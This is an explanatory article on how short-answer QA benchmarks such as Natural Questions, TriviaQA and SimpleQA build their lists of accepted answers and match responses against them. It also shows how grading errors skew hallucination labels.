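# Grading short answers against a list of accepted answers, and what such grades say about hallucination

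## What is graded, and the difference between correct, true and supported

Researchers often measure how much a language model knows by asking it short factual questions and comparing each response with a list of answers that people wrote beforehand. Natural Questions (NQ), a collection of real Google searches that Google published in 2019, is a standard source of questions. One of them is "what was the city of Beijing previously known as?", and the listed answer is "Peking". A system that responds "Jicheng" gets no credit, although Jicheng was the walled town that stood on the site about three thousand years ago. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) counts "Jicheng" as a credible answer that is missing from the list.

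The list leaves out more than one correct name. Over the centuries Beijing was also called Yanjing, Dadu and Peiping, and under the Liao dynasty it was called Nanjing, an answer many graders would take for a mix-up with another city. "Peking" is, if anything, the oddest entry, since it is an older English spelling of the city's current name, but it is also very probably what the person who typed the query wanted.

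Harsh marks of this kind lower a system's score and also affect research on hallucination, the usual word for a model making things up. Many researchers now label every response that fails the comparison a hallucination, which would include "Jicheng", and then test hallucination detectors against those labels.

### The question-answering task

Open-domain question answering means answering a factual question without being given a passage to read. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) formally defines the task as taking a question string and returning an answer string, with the system's builder free to choose where the evidence comes from. The paper also introduced NQ-open, the version of NQ that most of this work uses. NQ's annotators had marked answers on Wikipedia pages. Lee and colleagues kept the questions with short answers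 of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words) and discarded the pages. The test set has 3,610 questions, each with its accepted answers, which papers also call gold or reference answers. Under the usual rule, exact match, a response is marked correct if it equals any of the accepted answers after light clean-up such as lowercasing.

Systems can answer these questions with different amounts of help, and *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) compares the settings to school exams. In the open-book setting, a system can search an encyclopedia or the web, but nobody tells it where the answer is. In the closed-book setting, it has only what training left in its parameters, the numbers that make up the model. If the examiner supplies the right passage with the question, the task becomes reading comprehension, which is easier than either. In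 *NanoKnow* (2026), small models from the nanochat family answered the same NQ questions twice, first from memory and then with a passage from their own training text that contained the answer. Every model did far better with the passage.

Exact match compares only strings, so it gives an answer the same grade whether the system recalled it, read it or guessed it. A retrieval system leaves documents that someone can check afterwards, but a closed-book model does not. Roberts and colleagues concede that their closed-book model "distributes knowledge in its parameters in an inexplicable way".

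### Three judgements behind one mark

A single right-or-wrong mark may not distinguish between three judgements: that the response matches the list, that it is true, and that some stated evidence supports it. Benchmark reports tend to call a response "correct" when the grading has shown only that it matches the list.

"Jicheng" is true but doesn't match the list. Roberts and colleagues give a plainer example. Their model answered "where does the us launch space shuttles from" with a launch pad at the Kennedy Space Center, which is in Florida, and was marked wrong because the only accepted answer was "florida". A response can also match without being true when the list is wrong. Kamalloo and colleagues found "K'iche" listed as the largest ethnic group in Mexico today. The right answer is mestizos, but a system that answered "K'iche" would be marked correct.

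Most readers care about whether an answer is true, which is hard to settle by machine or by hand. Kamalloo and colleagues had two people with access to a search engine judge 1,490 responses to NQ-open questions. The two disagreed on 202 of them, mostly where the question was ambiguous, asked for a list or depended on the date. Ambiguity also affects one of the paper's own verdicts. Asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, replied "Jack Nicholson", with plenty of detail. The paper counts this as false because Nicholson won in 1976. But the 1976 ceremony honoured the films of 1975, so a reader who takes the year to mean the film year would accept the response.

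Support is a relation between a claim and a body of evidence, and it can hold even when the claim is false. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) count a claim s as supported by evidence P if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s". They deliberately do not judge whether s is true, since a source may be a bad one. To call a response supported or unsupported, one must therefore name the evidence. For example, a history of Beijing's names supports "Jicheng", but an article about the city's renaming in 1949 probably does not, and the bare entry "Peking" certainly does not.

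A document can also contain the accepted answer without supporting it. Lee and colleagues give the example of a question asking how many districts Alabama has, with the accepted answer "seven". One Wikipedia passage states that Alabama has seven congressional districts, while another states that it is one of seven states that tax food at the same rate as other goods. If a system answered "seven" and cited the tax passage, its answer would match the list and be true, but the passage would not support it.

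### Two meanings of hallucination

The word "hallucination" has the same split in its meaning. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), it came into use in machine translation, where it meant a translation that had nothing to do with the source sentence. Research on summaries also defined it relative to the source. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), a summary contains a hallucination if any part of it lacks support in the document, whether or not that part is true. One machine-written summary in the study mentioned the "2016" London mayoral election. The year was right, but it counted as a hallucination because the article never gave it.

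As models began to answer questions without a source document, "hallucination" increasingly came to mean a false statement about the world. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses Merriam-Webster's definition, "a plausible but false or misleading response". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) also uses the word for plausible falsehoods, but notes that others use it for text that isn't grounded in the training data or the prompt. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two senses as factuality hallucination and faithfulness hallucination.

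Some recent papers still use the older sense, but the source now includes the model's training data. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses "hallucination" only for output that is inconsistent with the model's input or its training data. Suppose a model's training text ends in September 2023, and in late 2024 someone asks it which city hosted the latest Summer Olympics. The answer "Tokyo" is false, because Paris hosted the 2024 Games, but it agrees with the training data, so it is not a hallucination by this definition. If the user instead supplies a document that gives the wrong host city for the 2024 Games and asks which city the document names, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though Paris was the real host. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) similarly counts a claim as a hallucination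 if the training data does not support it.

The choice between the two meanings of hallucination, unsupported and false, matters more when the source contains less information. In the summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied, over 90% of the hallucinations that added material from outside the document were also wrong, so the two meanings mostly applied to the same text. Kalai and colleagues can cover both meanings in one proof because they assume the training data contain no errors and so could not support a false statement. An answer list contains far less information than a news article or a training corpus. If the list contains only the word "Peking", it supports almost nothing else one might say about the city, though much of that is true.

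Liu and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with an example about Sherlock Holmes. A user gives a model a passage that puts Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asks where Holmes lives; the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination, and an open-domain question-answering researcher might not. Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation name its reference "world" and a rule for handling conflicts between sources. A claim can then be true, false or unknown in that world, and only a false one is a hallucination. They treat a fixed answer key as the special case in which checking truth means only looking for the response in a set. That lookup cannot return "unknown", and it marks "Jicheng" as false.

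Anyone who turns list comparisons into hallucination labels has to decide what the labels mean. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) distinguish the possible meanings in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Under a reference-faithfulness label, a response is hallucinated if any of its claims goes beyond what the accepted answers establish. Under a factual-correctness label, it is hallucinated only if a claim contradicts the accepted answers or is false. Suppose a system answers the Beijing question with "Peking, the spelling that The New York Times used until 1986". The name is on the list and the remark about the newspaper is true, so the response is not hallucinated under a factual-correctness label. It is hallucinated under a reference-faithfulness label, because the list contains nothing about newspapers. "Jicheng" is harder to label, because it contradicts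 "Peking" if we read the list as complete, but not if we allow that a city may have had several names.

Some researchers want a further condition, confidence. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that a hallucination is a wrong response given with no sign of doubt, which excludes abstentions such as "I don't know". They audited text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025 and found that only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought researchers should keep hallucination separate from expressed uncertainty, but 4 reported doing so in their own work. Without this distinction, a refusal can be labeled a hallucination. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026), a detector study, searches each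 response for an accepted answer and gives the label "hallucination" to a refusal that contains none.

### Wrong rejections and wrong acceptances

Under any of these definitions, a grader can make two kinds of error. It can grade a right response wrong, as with "Jicheng" (a wrong rejection), or grade a wrong response right (a wrong acceptance). The statistical terms "false positive" and "false negative" can be confusing here because their meaning depends on what the test is meant to detect. Roberts and colleagues call wrong rejections false negatives because they were looking for right answers, but Valjakka and colleagues are looking for hallucinations, so for them the same error is a false positive.

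| Error | Name if "right" is the positive class | Name if "hallucinated" is the positive class |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejection: a right response graded wrong | False negative | False positive |
| Wrong acceptance: a wrong response graded right | False positive | False negative |

Even a single paper can use "positive" and "negative" inconsistently. Roberts and colleagues re-checked by hand 150 responses that exact match had rejected. Their table labels the responses that were actually wrong "True Negative", but its caption calls them true positives. Detector studies also differ on which class is positive. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) treats an incorrect answer as the positive case, while *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the label 1 to a correct one.

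In an invented example, a system gives 100 responses, of which 60 are right and 40 are wrong. The grader wrongly rejects 12 and wrongly accepts 2, so it reports 50 right. Counting the other 50 as hallucinations gives a hallucination rate of 50%, although only 40% of the responses were wrong. The grader rejected 12 of the 60 right responses, which is a false-negative rate of 20% if "positive" means accepted as right, but a false-positive rate of 20% if "positive" means flagged as wrong. A claim that a grader "has few false positives" is therefore ambiguous unless we know which meaning its author is using.

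### Where NQ-open stands now

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) list NQ among the datasets that modern models have saturated, meaning that scores are now too high to tell frontier models apart. Studies of hallucination detectors still use NQ-open. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) describes it as one of two benchmarks "commonly employed in hallucination studies", and *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* (2026) uses all 3,610 questions. Bhatnagar and colleagues also use it, and explicitly treat correctness labels as a proxy for hallucination.

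This is partly habit, but a detector study also needs both right and wrong responses. Most of these studies use models of roughly four to eight billion parameters, which are small by present standards, and NQ-open is still hard for them. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) trains its detector only on questions the model knows, and one model of this size had notably fewer such questions on NQ-open.

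The label "hallucinated" would be less reliable for a much stronger model. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 5% of right responses and never accepts a wrong one. If the system is right half the time, about 5% of the responses labeled "hallucinated" are actually right. That share rises to nearly half if the system is right 95% of the time.

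## How the list of accepted answers is made

Google's annotators marked "Peking" as an answer on a Wikipedia page, and Lee and colleagues later copied the string, without the page, into a new dataset called NQ-open. Some grading errors come from the annotation and others from the copying. Newer benchmarks avoid many of these errors, mostly by choosing questions that need only a very short list of accepted answers.

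### Marking answers on a Wikipedia page

In *Natural Questions*, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues started from queries of eight words or more that several people had sent to Google within a short time. They used a few grammar rules to pick out likely questions. One rule kept queries in which a verb directly follows "who", such as "who owned most of the railroads in the 1800s". Another kept "american comedian on have i got news for you", which has no question word but is plainly a request for a name. The rules missed most questions that begin with "how to".

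The researchers then searched Google for each question and kept it only if a Wikipedia page appeared among the first five results. The annotators worked from that one page, so they could not list a correct answer that the page left out.

About 50 annotators labeled the questions, spending an average of 80 seconds on each. A single annotator took each question through three stages. The annotator first decided, before seeing the page, whether the question was good or bad. A bad question is ambiguous or incomprehensible, asks for an opinion, rests on a clearly false assumption, or is not clearly a request for facts. If the question was good, the annotator looked for a long answer, which is the first paragraph, table or list on the page that contains everything a reader needs to infer the answer. The annotator then marked a short answer inside the long answer, which could be an entity such as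 a name, a set of entities, or a yes or no.

The annotator could enter "null" instead of an answer at either of the last two stages. A null long answer means the page does not answer the question or the information is scattered over several paragraphs. Annotators found a long answer for 49% of the questions and a short answer for 36%. Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept the unanswered questions because they thought that deciding whether to answer was a core part of the task.

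An answered question in NQ therefore comes with a passage that supports the answer, and a null means that one particular page was not enough to answer the question. NQ-open leaves out both the supporting passages and the nulls.

The training set has 307,373 questions with one annotator each. Five people annotated each of the 7,830 development questions and 7,842 test questions, and Google kept the test answers secret. Kwiatkowski and colleagues score a system against these five annotations. If at least two annotators gave an answer, the system must match one of their answers. If fewer than two did, it must output null.

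Suppose that for the Beijing question one annotator marks "Peking", another marks "Peiping" and three enter null. The system must answer, and either name counts as correct, although only one annotator chose each. If the second annotator had also entered null, "Peking" would be marked wrong. The threshold requires two annotators to give an answer, but not the same answer, so one annotator's mistake can enter the list as easily as a correct answer.

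### How often annotators are right, and how often they agree

To measure the quality of single annotations, Kwiatkowski and colleagues drew 139 long answers at random and had four experts, who had written the guidelines, judge each one. The experts worked separately, then met to settle their disagreements. They did the same for short answers. They judged an answer correct if that was clear beyond reasonable doubt, and wrong if there was no convincing evidence for it. They used a middle category for answers that would satisfy one reasonable person while another could still raise a doubt.

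| Experts' verdict | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59% | 51% |
| Correct but debatable | 31% | 33% |
| Wrong | 10% | 16% |

The paper reports 84% precision for short answers, which is the sum of the first two rows. That figure is fair if one agrees with the paper that debatable answers are still useful to the person asking. But only about half of the short answers were beyond dispute, and roughly one in six was wrong.

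Precision is the share of listed answers that are right. Wrong rejections depend more on how many right answers the list is missing. To study this, the researchers collected 24 more annotations per question from other annotators, for a total of 25. The most common short answer to a question accounted for 64% of the short-answer annotations, and the three most common for 90%. Long answers varied less, with the most common covering 83% and the top two 96%. People mostly agreed on which passage answers the question but disagreed about which words in it to mark.

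The same data support the threshold of two in five. When at least 40% of the 25 annotators had found a long answer, the experts judged over 93% of the sampled answers correct or debatable. When fewer had, the experts judged more than a third of the sampled answers wrong.

The question "where is blood pumped after it leaves the right ventricle" produced the widest spread, with 11 distinct short answers that the paper counts as correct. Fourteen of the 25 annotators marked some part of the phrase "to the lungs". Six of these took the whole phrase, four took "the lungs" and four took "lungs". Another six thought this too vague and chose something more precise, such as a phrase that follows the blood through the pulmonary valve and "into the left and right main pulmonary arteries". The last five decided that no short answer was adequate. (This breakdown allows for at most nine different annotations,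 so the count of 11 perhaps includes separate phrases marked by the same person.)

The annotators in this group differed on how much detail the questioner wanted and on where a phrase begins. None of them got the anatomy wrong, since blood does go to the lungs, through the pulmonary arteries.

These differences would affect a grade. If we drew five of the 25 annotators at random and used their answers as the list, there would be about a 12% chance that none of the five had marked "lungs" or "the lungs". In that case, a system that answered "lungs" would fail exact match, even if the clean-up removed the word "the" and "to the lungs" were on the list.

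Kwiatkowski and colleagues also scored people by the rule they apply to systems. A single annotator, compared with five others, reached 63.4% precision and 52.6% recall on short answers. So the rule accepted less than two thirds of the short answers given by a trained person who had read the same page. Some of the rejected answers were mistakes, and others were answers to questions that fewer than two of the five had answered. But a good part of the gap probably comes from answers like "lungs". Taking the most common answer from 20 annotators raised the figures to 79.1% and 72.6%, which the researchers treat as the practical ceiling for a system.

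### From NQ to NQ-open

Lee and colleagues wanted a test in which systems find their own evidence, so they needed only questions and answer strings. They dropped the pages and the questions without a short answer. They also dropped every answer longer than five tokens, because such answers tend to look more like snippets copied from a page than the standard form of an answer. Of the 307,373 training questions, 87,925 remained, and they split these into 79,168 for training and 8,757 for development. Google kept its test answers secret, so they took their test questions from NQ's development set, where 3,610 of 7,830 remained after the same cuts.

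The conversion suited its purpose, but it removed null as a possible right answer. In the original NQ, a system could be right to decline to answer, and the annotators had marked more than half of the questions null. In NQ-open, an abstention never matches an accepted answer. Some of the discarded questions were answerable, since a null refers to only one page and another page might well have had the answer. Still, they were the only questions in the dataset on which a system could have earned credit for abstaining.

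Discarding the page also discards the explanation of why an answer is right. In the Alabama districts example, the accepted answer is just the word "seven", and a grader cannot tell from the list which passage about Alabama to look for. Reference-faithfulness labels also become much harsher, because a grader who had the long answer could have counted everything in it as established.

The page also helped to show what the question meant. Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2021) write in *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* that NQ questions are often ambiguous without it, and they cite earlier work that found ambiguity in about half of them. Their example is "who has the most superbowl rings", which could refer to a player, a team, or any person, including coaches. The guidelines told annotators to reject ambiguous questions, but ambiguity is easy to overlook when one reading comes to mind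 at once. The annotator's Wikipedia page would at least have shown a grader which reading the annotator had in mind.

The five-token limit removes the long answers of the annotators who took the most care to be exact, such as the phrase about the pulmonary arteries. It can also make a complete list incomplete. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for nq_open* shows one item in full, the query "names of the metropolitan municipalities in south africa". Its seven accepted answers are the full official names of Buffalo City, Ekurhuleni, eThekwini, Johannesburg, Mangaung, Nelson Mandela Bay and Tshwane, such as "City of Johannesburg Metropolitan Municipality".

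South Africa has eight metropolitan municipalities, but Cape Town is missing from the list. The five-token rule probably excluded it, because its full name, "City of Cape Town Metropolitan Municipality", has six words, one more than the longest names on the list.

The item's second fault is that NQ-open treats the members of a set as alternative answers. The person who typed the query wanted all the names, and NQ lets an annotator mark a set of entities as one short answer. Under exact match, a response that names only Buffalo City's municipality is graded correct, while one that correctly lists all eight is graded wrong because it does not equal any single entry. That complete answer would be labeled a hallucination in a study that turns grades into labels.

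### Adding other names: TriviaQA

A benchmark can lengthen its lists without hiring more annotators. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) collected 95,956 questions with their answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. If an answer has a Wikipedia entry, the benchmark also accepts every alias that Wikipedia records for it. In a sample of 200 questions, about 93% of the answers were Wikipedia titles. The rest were numbers and free phrases, for which the list contains only the quiz site's answer.

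Aliases cover different names for the same answer, but not other right answers to the question. They also sometimes cause a wrong answer to be accepted. In the Beijing question, the rule would probably accept "Beijing" as a former name of Beijing, since Wikipedia treats "Peking" as another name for the same city.

TriviaQA also found answers and evidence in the opposite order from NQ. Joshi and colleagues took each answer from the quiz site, then searched Wikipedia and the web for documents containing the answer string. A human annotator who tried to answer from those documents found enough evidence for 79.7% of the questions with Wikipedia pages and 75.4% of those with web pages. For the rest, the documents contained the answer string but not enough evidence to answer the question.

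Quiz writers know the answer beforehand and want it to be the only one, so they add clues. One TriviaQA question asks who became president of the Mormons in 1844, organised their settlement of Utah in 1847 and founded Salt Lake City. The last clue alone is enough to identify Brigham Young. Lee and colleagues consider such hints a worse bias than the one in NQ, where annotators depend on what a search engine shows them. The clues make the list of accepted answers more reliable, because few other answers fit. But people who want to know something seldom have three facts about the answer to put in a query, so TriviaQA leaves out most of the vague questions people type into a search box.

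### Questions written to have one answer: SimpleQA

OpenAI took the same idea further in SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). Human trainers wrote each question to have a single, indisputable answer. They could not ask "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet", because both "Chicago" and the name of the law firm where they met would be correct. They had to ask "which city" or "which company" instead, and "what year" or "what date" rather than "when". The answer also had to stay the same over time, so a question about the partner of a character in *Grey's Anatomy* had to name the season. Trainers could not add "as of 2023", because the researchers thought it contrived.

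The trainer who wrote each SimpleQA question also supplied a link to a page that supports the answer. A second trainer then answered the question without seeing the first one's answer, and the two trainers' sources had to come from at least two websites. The researchers dropped the question if the two answers differed or if the second trainer thought the answer could change or be disputed. NQ, by contrast, accepts all the answers when five people give five different ones.

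To estimate how many errors were left, a third trainer answered 1,000 of the finished questions. An automatic grader marked 56 of these answers wrong, and the researchers read all 56. The grader was wrong in 15 cases, and in 13 the third trainer had answered incompletely or misread a source. The other 28 were due to problems in the benchmark itself, so the researchers estimated its error rate at about 3%.

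The remaining faults show how hard it is to write a question with only one answer. Some questions about the distance between two cities didn't specify whether it was by road or by air. Reputable sources give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015, so a question about the year has two right answers.

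SimpleQA deliberately excludes questions with several answers, questions about the present and questions on which sources disagree, so a list of one accepted answer is nearly always enough. The Beijing question could not be included as it stands. A trainer would have to narrow it, perhaps to "Which spelling of Beijing's name did The New York Times use until 1986?", which is no longer what the person who typed the query asked. A model may be especially likely to mislead someone on the kinds of questions that SimpleQA excludes.

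### Reconciling sources and widening numbers: SimpleQA Verified

Haas and colleagues at Google cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions. They removed many of the questions to make the set more balanced. For example, SimpleQA had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They also dropped 809 questions, regardless of the quality of the answers, because the publishers of the supporting pages restrict how AI companies use their sites.

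The researchers then used search-equipped models and SimpleQA's own links to look for conflicting sources. If the answer was not a number, they corrected it where they could and removed the question if it was clearly ambiguous or if the sources pointed to different answers. They kept a question with a numeric answer only if all the sources fell within 5% of SimpleQA's figure. These checks removed 145 (12%) of the 1,218 questions left after earlier steps.

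They then replaced just under half of the single numbers with ranges, and chose the margin for each question by the kind of quantity.

| Kind of answer | Accepted margin | Share of the numeric answers |
|---|---|---|
| Small count (50 or less) or a quantity that is exact by nature | None | 44% |
| Medium-sized quantity, generally 51 to 10,000 | About 1% either way | 42% |
| Very large quantity, generally above 10,000 | About 5% either way | 6% |
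| Identifier, code or faulty value | No range assigned | 8% |

One question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 54 United Nations missions and agencies in 2019. SimpleQA's answer is 8,282, and the new key accepts any number from 8,199 to 8,365. The new key therefore accepts a model's answer of 8,333, which the old key counted as wrong.

That seems reasonable for a headcount, since reports may differ. The rule is looser for large numbers. Another question asks for "the exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The listed figure is 2,111,578 and the range runs from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157, so a response that is off by 100,000 passes. The allowed error also jumps at 10,000. Taken literally, the rule allows an error of 99 on a figure of 9,900 and of 505 on a figure of 10,100. Ranges reduce wrong rejections, but each also accepts some false numbers.

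The 12% that Haas and colleagues removed is far more than the 3% error rate that Wei and colleagues had estimated for the same benchmark. One likely reason is that the two checks applied different standards, since two sources can conflict even when the listed answer is right. Another is that these benchmarks select for hard questions. In SimpleQA, a trainer could continue with a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models had got it wrong. When Haas and colleagues had to choose between similar questions, they preferred those that three leading models had all got wrong. A model that gives the right answer is marked wrong if the listed answer is wrong, so selecting for difficulty also favors questions with wrong listed answers.

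Filtering out easy questions can sharply raise the share of questions with a wrong accepted answer. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong accepted answer, and that good models answer 800 of the other 970 correctly. If we drop the questions that the models seem to get right, 170 sound questions and all 30 faulty ones remain, so the share of faulty questions rises from 3% to 15%. Any benchmark that filters for difficulty therefore needs a careful check of its answers afterwards.

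### Real queries with stable answers: FACTS Parametric

Accepted answers can go out of date. Google collected the NQ questions in 2017 and 2018, and some of the answers have since changed. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, used a language model to pick out the time-sensitive questions among NQ's 7,830 development items and then searched the web for current answers. About 10% of the questions were time-sensitive, and for 24% of those, or about 2.5% of all items, the listed answer no longer matched what the search found in July 2025. The true figure could be lower, because a manual check found that about one in ten of the retrieved answers was inaccurate. TriviaQA had the same problem in less than 1% of its items, since only 2% of its questions are time-sensitive.

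FACTS Parametric is a Google benchmark of 2,104 questions that tries to reflect the interests of real users while avoiding this problem. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, began with questions that many users care about and chose the less common topics among them. Each question must ask for a single fact, and must include a date if that fact could change. For example, "Who was the US president in 1995?" is acceptable only because it includes the year. The answer must also appear on a Wikipedia page, because nearly all language models have probably seen Wikipedia in training. A model that misses a question has therefore failed to recall something it was very likely shown.

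Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, drafted the accepted answers with the help of web search. The researchers kept a question only if none of five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) gave the same answer from memory. This filter favours wrong drafts for the reason just given, so the accuracy of the accepted answers depends heavily on the human check that followed. Three annotators checked each answer, searched beyond the page they had received, and counted an answer as inaccurate if reliable sources disputed it. But they saw the draft before they started. SimpleQA's second trainer had to answer independently, which is a stricter test because someone who has just read a plausible answer may not look hard for another.

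Some of the resulting questions still read like search queries, such as "kevin abstract hometown" and "triphosgene boiling point (°C)". The accepted answer to the second is 206 °C, with a range from 203 to 206. Another is "cristian mijares record", for which the accepted answer is a boxer's record of 59 wins, 9 losses and 2 draws. The question gives no date, so the correct answer will change if he fights again. FACTS Parametric is closer to what people ask than SimpleQA is, but like SimpleQA it leaves out disputed facts, facts about the present, facts that Wikipedia lacks and anything with more than one answer.

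### Lists for questions with several answers

Two benchmarks from 2026 address the last of these gaps. For *ListQA* (2026), 44 annotators wrote questions whose answers come from Wikipedia tables, and a second person validated each question. An audit of 481 questions found errors in 8 (1.7%), mostly because the question was ambiguous. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) draws its answer sets from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Two annotators checked whether each answer is true and whether the set is complete, a check that NQ never had. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.94.

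Such agreement is possible because someone has already catalogued the facts, such as who won a given award in a given year. It is harder to agree on a complete list of Beijing's former names, because people would first have to decide whether the walled town of Jicheng was already Beijing.

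## How a response is matched against the list

A short program can grade responses against a benchmark's list of accepted answers. It cleans up the response and every accepted answer in the same way, compares the response with each answer, and keeps the best result. Programs differ in how they clean up the text and what they count as a match, and both choices can change a grade.

### Cleaning up the text

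The usual clean-up comes from SQuAD, a 2016 reading-comprehension dataset in which every answer is a phrase from a passage that comes with the question. Naver, a South Korean internet company, hosts a copy of the official grading script, which performs four steps in this order:

1. It changes capitals to lower case.
2. It deletes punctuation.
3. It removes the words "a", "an" and "the".
4. It reduces each run of spaces to a single space and trims the ends.

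"The Kennedy Space Center." becomes "kennedy space center", so a system can't lose the point over a capital letter or a full stop. Other software reuses these functions from the official script, including the *squad* module of AllenNLP, a library for language research.

The second step causes a fault that Kamalloo and colleagues found in NQ-open, where "s-block" failed to match "s block". The script deletes the hyphen without adding a space, so "s-block" becomes "sblock", while "s block" remains two words. The two strings then share no words, so the response scores zero even under a rule that gives partial credit.

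VisualQA's *Results Format Overview*, the grading instructions for a benchmark of questions about images, avoids this by replacing most punctuation with a space, so both strings become "s block". But the same change turns "e-mail" into "e mail", which no longer matches "email", while SQuAD's script treats "e-mail" and "email" as equal. VisualQA also turns number words into digits. SQuAD's script does not, so a system that answered "7" to the Alabama question would not match the accepted answer "seven".

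Clean-up can also erase differences that matter. SQuAD's script deletes decimal points and minus signs, so "3.5 million" matches "35 million" and "-5" matches "5". It also deletes the word "a", so "vitamin A" becomes "vitamin". If the accepted answer is just "A", as it might be for a question about a blood type, the script leaves an empty string. A simple containment check would then accept every response, because every string contains the empty string. Such answers are probably rare in NQ-open, but anyone who applies the script to new questions should look for them.

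### Exact match, containment and patterns

Exact match gives each response 1 or 0, with no partial credit, and the score for a whole test is the percentage of responses that get 1. In an example from Stanford's *default final project handout squad track*, a system that answers "Einstein" gets 0 because the accepted answer is "Albert Einstein".

Containment accepts a response if an accepted answer appears anywhere in it. *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations* (2025) applies both rules to NQ-open after the same clean-up, and reports the containment score as "accuracy". That score is not directly comparable with another paper's exact-match accuracy, because the two are calculated under different rules.

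Containment matching marks a response correct if an accepted answer appears anywhere in it. This is useful when a model replies in full sentences, but it also marks "It is not Paris" correct when the accepted answer is "Paris". If the program compares characters instead of whole words, it finds "Niger" in "Nigeria" and, when it ignores case, "Oman" in "Romania".

The result of a containment check also depends on which string is searched for inside the other. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) reports containment next to exact match because accepted answers in two of its datasets sometimes begin with a preposition that correct responses leave out. Searching for the accepted answer inside the response would not fix this, since "Gospel of Luke" does not contain "in the Gospel of Luke". The program would also have to search for the response inside the accepted answer, and then a response of "Luke",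 or even "in", would pass.

Benchmark designers can also write accepted answers as regular expressions, patterns that can each match many strings. Kamalloo and colleagues found that exact match treats "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and "B. R. Ambedkar" as different answers. The pattern `(Bhimrao Ramji|B\. ?R\.) Ambedkar` matches both, and also "B.R. Ambedkar", because the question mark makes the space before it optional. But the pattern's author has to foresee the variants, and a pattern for "Peking" will match "Jicheng" only if the author knows that name.

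Kamalloo and colleagues tested patterns on CuratedTREC 2002, a set of 444 older questions whose accepted answers are written as patterns. Pattern matching gave seven systems an average accuracy 9.9 points lower than human graders did, whereas exact match on NQ-open gave a larger group of systems an accuracy about 24 points lower. The smaller gap may not be due entirely to the patterns, because the makers of CuratedTREC had also removed ambiguous and outdated questions.

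### Scoring partial overlap

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. (SQuAD's script splits text at spaces, so a token here is simply a word.) Suppose that, after clean-up, the response has *n* words, the accepted answer has *m* words, and they have *c* words in common. If a word occurs more than once, the script counts it as often as it occurs in both. Precision *P* is the share of the response's words that are in the accepted answer, and recall *R* is the share of the accepted answer's words that are in the response:

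P = c / n  
R = c / m  
F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2c / (n + m)

If *c* is zero, F1 is zero. With several accepted answers, the script computes F1 for each and keeps the highest. "Einstein" scores 2/3 against "Albert Einstein" because its only word is right but it has just one of the accepted answer's two words.

ROUGE-L, which researchers developed to assess summaries, also takes word order into account. It replaces *c* with *L*, the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in both strings in the same order, with gaps allowed:

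ROUGE-L = 2L / (n + m)

The date "4 July 1960" has the same three words as "July 4, 1960", so its token F1 is 1. The longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both dates has two words, so its ROUGE-L is 2/3. It fails both exact match and containment.

Studies that need a yes-or-no grade apply a threshold to either score. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which criticizes the use of ROUGE in tests of hallucination detectors, follows earlier work in counting a response as hallucinated if it scores below 0.3.

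A program can also compare the characters in the response with those in an accepted answer. Llabrés, Serra Ortega and colleagues (2026) do this in *ICDAR2026 Competition on Multimodal Reasoning over Documents in Multiple Domains*, which grades answers about maps, comics, engineering drawings and other documents. Their program first checks whether both strings are the same date, or the same number with the same unit. If not, it counts the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into the other, divides by the length of the longer string, and subtracts the result from 1. The response passes if this similarity is above 0.9.

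This permits one wrong character in a string of 11 or more, which allows for spelling mistakes but can also accept a wrong answer. If the accepted answer were "Apollo 11 lunar module", the response "Apollo 12 lunar module" would score 0.95 and pass.

The table applies all these rules to two responses to the Beijing question, with "Peking" as the only accepted answer.

| Rule | "Beijing was previously known as Peking" (right) | "It was not called Peking" (wrong) |
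|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Rejected | Rejected |
| Containment | Accepted | Accepted |
| Pattern `Peking`, found anywhere | Accepted | Accepted |
| Token F1 | 2/7 = 0.286 | 2/6 = 0.333 |
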